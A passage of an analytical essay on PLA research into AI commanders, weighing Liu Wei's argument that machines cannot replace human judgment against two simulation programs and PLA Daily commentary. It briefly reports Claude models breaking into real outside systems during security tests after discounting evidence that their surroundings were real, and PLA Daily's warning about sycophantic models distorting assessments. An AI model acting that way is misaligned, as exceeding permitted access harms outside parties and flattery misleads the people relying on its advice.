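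An opinion article in China Daily (2024) makes the same argument. Liu almost certainly wrote it, since its author is the director of the human–machine interaction laboratory at his university, a post he has held. He asks countries to share information, cooperate on the technical problems, respect the rules and keep military AI under human control.

China's official position is more definite. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* that China wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones in the Geneva talks, which are held under a treaty on conventional weapons. Guo and Su (2026) report in *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展* that in May of that year the head of a PLA delegation opposed lethal intelligent weapons without human control and supported a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe".

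Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a major global convention unlikely in the short term, as Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'*. Negotiators would also have to decide how much human control is enough. For example, an operator may be able to stop a drone only until the enemy jams the radio. Neither Liu's principles nor a general promise of human control settles whether an army may launch such a drone.

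## Chinese AI commanders as a test of his argument

While Liu was arguing that a program could not replace a commander, researchers at PLA universities were building programs to do parts of the job. Two of these projects are public. One program takes the commander's place in war games, and the other assists the commander at a battalion headquarters. Both teams published in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. Their results bear on Liu's argument, much of which rests on claims about what machines cannot do, though neither team set out to test it.

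### A commander that stays in the laboratory

The first program comes from the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Its designers wanted to test plans for large campaigns by running them repeatedly on a computer. Someone has to make the top decisions when a plan goes wrong, but the PLA does not have enough senior commanders to sit through every run. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) describe the program in *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*. They designed it to stand in for these commanders so that a simulated joint campaign could run without people.

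The program imitates a human commander, including human weaknesses. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, its default personality is a calm, experienced strategist who remembers similar situations and quickly forms a workable plan. Researchers can make it bolder, like Peng Dehuai, who surprised American forces in the Korean War, or more careful, like Lin Biao. They also limited its memory, so the program deletes some of its stored knowledge when the memory is full.

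The AI program has supreme command over every branch of the PLA, but only in war games. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen explains that only the Party's Central Military Commission may mobilize the army, so the program stays in the laboratory.

The way the program decides is awkward for Liu. Jia and colleagues based it on a theory of "natural decision-making", presumably from the research Gary Klein began by studying fire commanders. Liu's "leapfrog" phenomenon is much the same thing. He treats it as a strength of trained people, but the program does a version of it by searching stored cases. It would presumably struggle with a battle unlike any of those cases.

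The adjustable personality fits Liu's argument better. Whether to lose 2,000 soldiers to take a port a week earlier is a value judgment, and a researcher makes it in advance by choosing Peng's or Lin's personality. The program then applies that judgment for the rest of the campaign. If an ally drops out on the third day and the port no longer matters, someone has to notice that the program now needs a different personality.

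The EurAsian Times reports that the virtual commander has identified new threats and made new plans to meet them, but gives no win rate or comparison with officers, so how well it fights is unknown. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the designers limited the program's memory, normally a strength of computers, to make it a realistic substitute for a general. To test Liu's claim, they would have to remove the limit and have the program play against good officers, some of them with machines of their own.

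### The battalion assistant

The second program is closer to what Liu recommends. A team led by Bo Huang at the National University of Defense Technology published it on March 12, 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The program connects large language models to live battlefield data. It picks out the important reports, combines fragments from several sources into one account, and shows the commander where the real dangers are and what he still does not know.

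The team tested the AI in a simulated beach landing, with troops and armor pushing inland. They compared it with five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. The best-known result is that the AI was 43 percent faster, but accounts differ about what it was faster than. CW Pakistan's headline compares it with human commanders, while the article describes a command team that acted 43 percent faster "than before". The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions faster than experienced commanders.

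The difference matters a great deal for Liu's argument. If the same people were faster with the program than without it, the test compared a human–machine team with people alone, which would supply half of the comparison missing from his book. If the program competed against the experts by itself, the result is about replacing them. The first reading fits a tool designed to assist a commander, but it cannot be confirmed from the reports.

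Five people is also a small group, so one slow officer can skew the average. If five officers take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22 minutes to reach a decision, their average is 12 minutes, and a machine that needs just under seven is 43 percent quicker. Without the slowest officer, the average falls to 9.5 minutes and the machine's advantage to 28 percent.

Besides speed, the team measured how well the system coped with electronic jamming. CW Pakistan reports that it recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy, which people could not match under the same conditions. The Defense Post instead describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying relevant information. That would be a harder test of Liu's theory than recall, which computers are already good at, because judging relevance requires a sense of what the commander is trying to achieve, and the theory assigns that to humans.

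Neither account mentions whether the landing succeeded more often, how many simulated soldiers died or whether the decisions were better. Speed could help Liu's commander indirectly, by leaving more time to question the program's advice. If the program cut a 10-minute decision by 43 percent, it would free a little over four minutes, though most armies would probably use that time to attack sooner.

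Jamming is also easier for a system to handle than deception. When jamming cuts off information, a system with a good memory can manage for a while on what it already has, but it will also remember false information from a decoy. If the program filters out "noise", an enemy can try to make a real attack look like noise. None of the reports mentions anyone whose job was to fool the system, so the test doesn't address Liu's argument about deception.

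Sources differ on whether the system has been deployed. CW Pakistan writes that it is already part of a command platform for battalions, whereas The Defense Post describes China as testing it. Much of the English coverage of both projects is based on reports in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the newspaper had earlier misreported another paper from the same journal as describing a "military AI" that did not exist. By its account, the supposed experiments were only prompts typed into a chatbot and the chatbot's answers.

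### What a simulation leaves out

Some people in the PLA are skeptical of laboratory results too. Zhang Xicheng, writing in PLA Daily on November 25, 2026, wants China to race ahead with intelligentized warfare but warns that systems that stay in laboratories and on display stands will not become real fighting ability. He wants units to use them in training against a live opponent.

A simulated enemy can only do what its designers thought of. If they assume the defenders will fight on the beach, but the real defenders plan to withdraw to the hills and shell the beach from there, a thousand runs will produce precise figures for a battle the defenders don't intend to fight. Liu's objection to AlphaGo therefore applies to war games too, and equally to officers who have only fought in exercises.

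The army's own officers can also falsify the data. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's purges give officers a reason to report what their superiors want to hear. In its disciplinary rules from the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warns against "fabricated training results". Programs that rely on reports about readiness and supplies would take in this false information, while those that work mainly from sensors would be much less affected.

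Suppose a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles work when only 60 do. If a program uses that report to plan a river crossing with 90 vehicles, the force will be 30 short. A general might make the same mistake, but he could also remember that this brigade always exaggerates, or go and inspect the vehicles. Liu worries about an enemy corrupting an army's data, and Lim's argument suggests that he should also worry about false data from his own side.

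A simulation also cannot reproduce the politics of a war or the knowledge that the losses will be real. It is hard to say whether these make a commander's decisions better or worse. Fear and exhaustion make people misjudge things, as Liu admits, but a commander who knows that his soldiers will die may look harder for another way to take the port.

### The three hurdles in 2026

Liu's more general argument against AI, in chapter 4 of the 2023 book, is that it cannot overcome three hurdles: interpretability, learning and common sense. AI has changed a great deal since he wrote it, and some of his objections hold up better than others.

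Liu's point about interpretability, the extent to which people can understand why a system gave a particular answer, has held up best. A language model can explain its recommendation clearly, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced it. Li and colleagues still count poor interpretability among AI's main limitations. Mathematicians can work around the problem because a computer can check a proof line by line, however a model found it, but nobody can check a military order that way, such as one to cross a river at dawn.

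But experienced commanders are hard to interpret too. Someone who makes a decision after a glance at the map often cannot explain how he did it, and Liu regards this as a mark of skill. If being unable to explain a decision disqualifies the machine, it should also count somewhat against the general. Liu could correctly answer that people can question a general afterwards and punish him, but that is an argument about responsibility rather than interpretability.

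His argument about the second hurdle, learning, has held up worst, because it is no longer plausible that AI systems can only repeat patterns from their training. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, including many that nobody gave them as examples. They have also proved famous open conjectures. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. OpenAI's October 2026 proof uses a construction that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had spent years on the problem, considers completely new.

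The part of this hurdle that remains is feedback. A model working on a proof can have a step checked within seconds, and it can try again thousands of times. A commander may wait weeks to learn whether a decision was good and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that machines can command, although it removes one reason to think they never could.

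Common sense is the unwritten knowledge of how people and things behave, such as the fact that soldiers who have not slept for two nights will be slow. Today's models have a lot of this knowledge and could hardly complete long tasks without it, but they can still fail at the more basic job of recognizing what kind of situation they are in. In September 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. This is a bad sign for any AI commander trained entirely in war games.

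People also confuse exercises with reality. In November 1979 a training scenario made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles and stood the forces down. An AI commander would need a similar independent check.

### Liu's work since 2024

Liu has kept the core of his theory but now puts more emphasis on the setting in which people and machines work. In 2024 he published *人机环境系统智能* ("Human-machine environment system intelligence") with Tan Wenhui and Liu Xin. Its subtitle is "Beyond Human-Machine Fusion", whereas in his earlier book he promised to go beyond artificial intelligence. By adding "environment", he returns to the field of his doctorate, which Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile program, had championed.

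The change of emphasis helps in judging the AI commanders. If intelligence belongs to the whole system, a good result on a simulated beach applies only to that program, working with those officers on that beach. Moving the program to a mountain brigade with poor radios would create a different system, which would need new tests.

Liu's practical advice has changed little as the machines have improved. In his 2026 article on intelligence, he still leaves the commander to judge what the enemy may do next, even though the battalion assistant is designed to identify the real dangers.

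Other Chinese researchers use his vocabulary without accepting his conclusion. Li and colleagues cite the 2024 book, but they describe human–machine fusion as an intermediate form on the way from weak to strong AI. That makes the partnership temporary, as it was for Licklider. Their review also shows how little public evidence there is from China. The eight military systems in its table of examples all come from American agencies or Western companies, and include Palantir software and the Aegis system for defending ships. One of the few Chinese military studies they assess describes a method for combining human and machine views of a battle. The method improved understanding of the situation but worked less efficiently when something unexpected happened, which is when a commander most needs help.

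### Liu and the army's newspaper

On December 3, 2026, PLA Daily divided work between algorithms and people in a way close to Liu's division between calculation and suanji. It credited algorithms with fast computation, pattern recognition and the processing of huge amounts of information, and left it to people to understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgments and bear final responsibility. The similarity is not evidence that Liu influenced the newspaper, since surveys of Chinese military writing had already found the view to be common by 2020.

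Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found that the number explicitly giving the human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase comes from growth in the newspaper's AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of that coverage giving the commander the final say rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent. Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article, and he notes that an official newspaper cannot show what officers privately think.

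The main official reason for keeping humans in command is that only a person can answer for the risks of war. Lim found that PLA Daily makes this case in the language of command and the battlefield more than 20 times as often as in the language of Party control, although the two are hard to separate in the PLA. Liu relies more on deception and the limits of machines. Unlike the claim about responsibility, these arguments could be proved wrong by an experiment.

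One weakness of the responsibility argument is that a commander who approves a machine's plan after 10 seconds is responsible for it on paper but has hardly made a decision. CW Pakistan also describes a tendency in the PLA to avoid taking responsibility for decisions. An officer with that habit may welcome an AI recommendation because he can blame it later.

Diplomacy also affects the official line. When the defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned in March 2026 against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, he was answering a question about the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran.

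PLA Daily goes further than Liu Wei on flattery. Liu Zhen's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports on the newspaper's 2026 article about AI models that agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. The newspaper attributes this behaviour to the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. It warns that such a model could distort an assessment to support a choice the commander has already made, and ignore the alternatives.

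Liu worries mostly about people who accept the machine's view, but a machine that tends to agree with its user poses a different problem, because its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose a commander is 60 percent sure that the enemy will attack the bridge. If an independent adviser would agree 80 percent of the time when he is right and 20 percent when he is wrong, the adviser's agreement should raise his confidence to 86 percent. If a flattering adviser would agree 95 percent of the time when he is right and 85 percent when he is wrong, the adviser's agreement should raise his confidence only to 63 percent. A commander who mistakes the flattering adviser for the independent one will be much too confident. The battalion assistant is built on language models, and the published accounts of its test do not mention flattery.

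In an October 2026 article titled 军规先于算法 ("Military rules before algorithms"), PLA Daily pointed out that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organization, tactics and command. Liu's recommendations fit this view. Zhang Xicheng is more critical of personnel. He complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old experience and habits, which is a reasonable caution against Liu's trust in experienced officers.

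The PLA's spending suggests that it wants the machines soon. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, which cover AI for command, intelligence and targeting. According to Lim, the same researchers think China's leaders may hope that AI will make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The purges have made the shortage of experienced officers worse, removing five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Liu's design needs officers who can tell when a machine is wrong, and training them takes much longer than installing the software.
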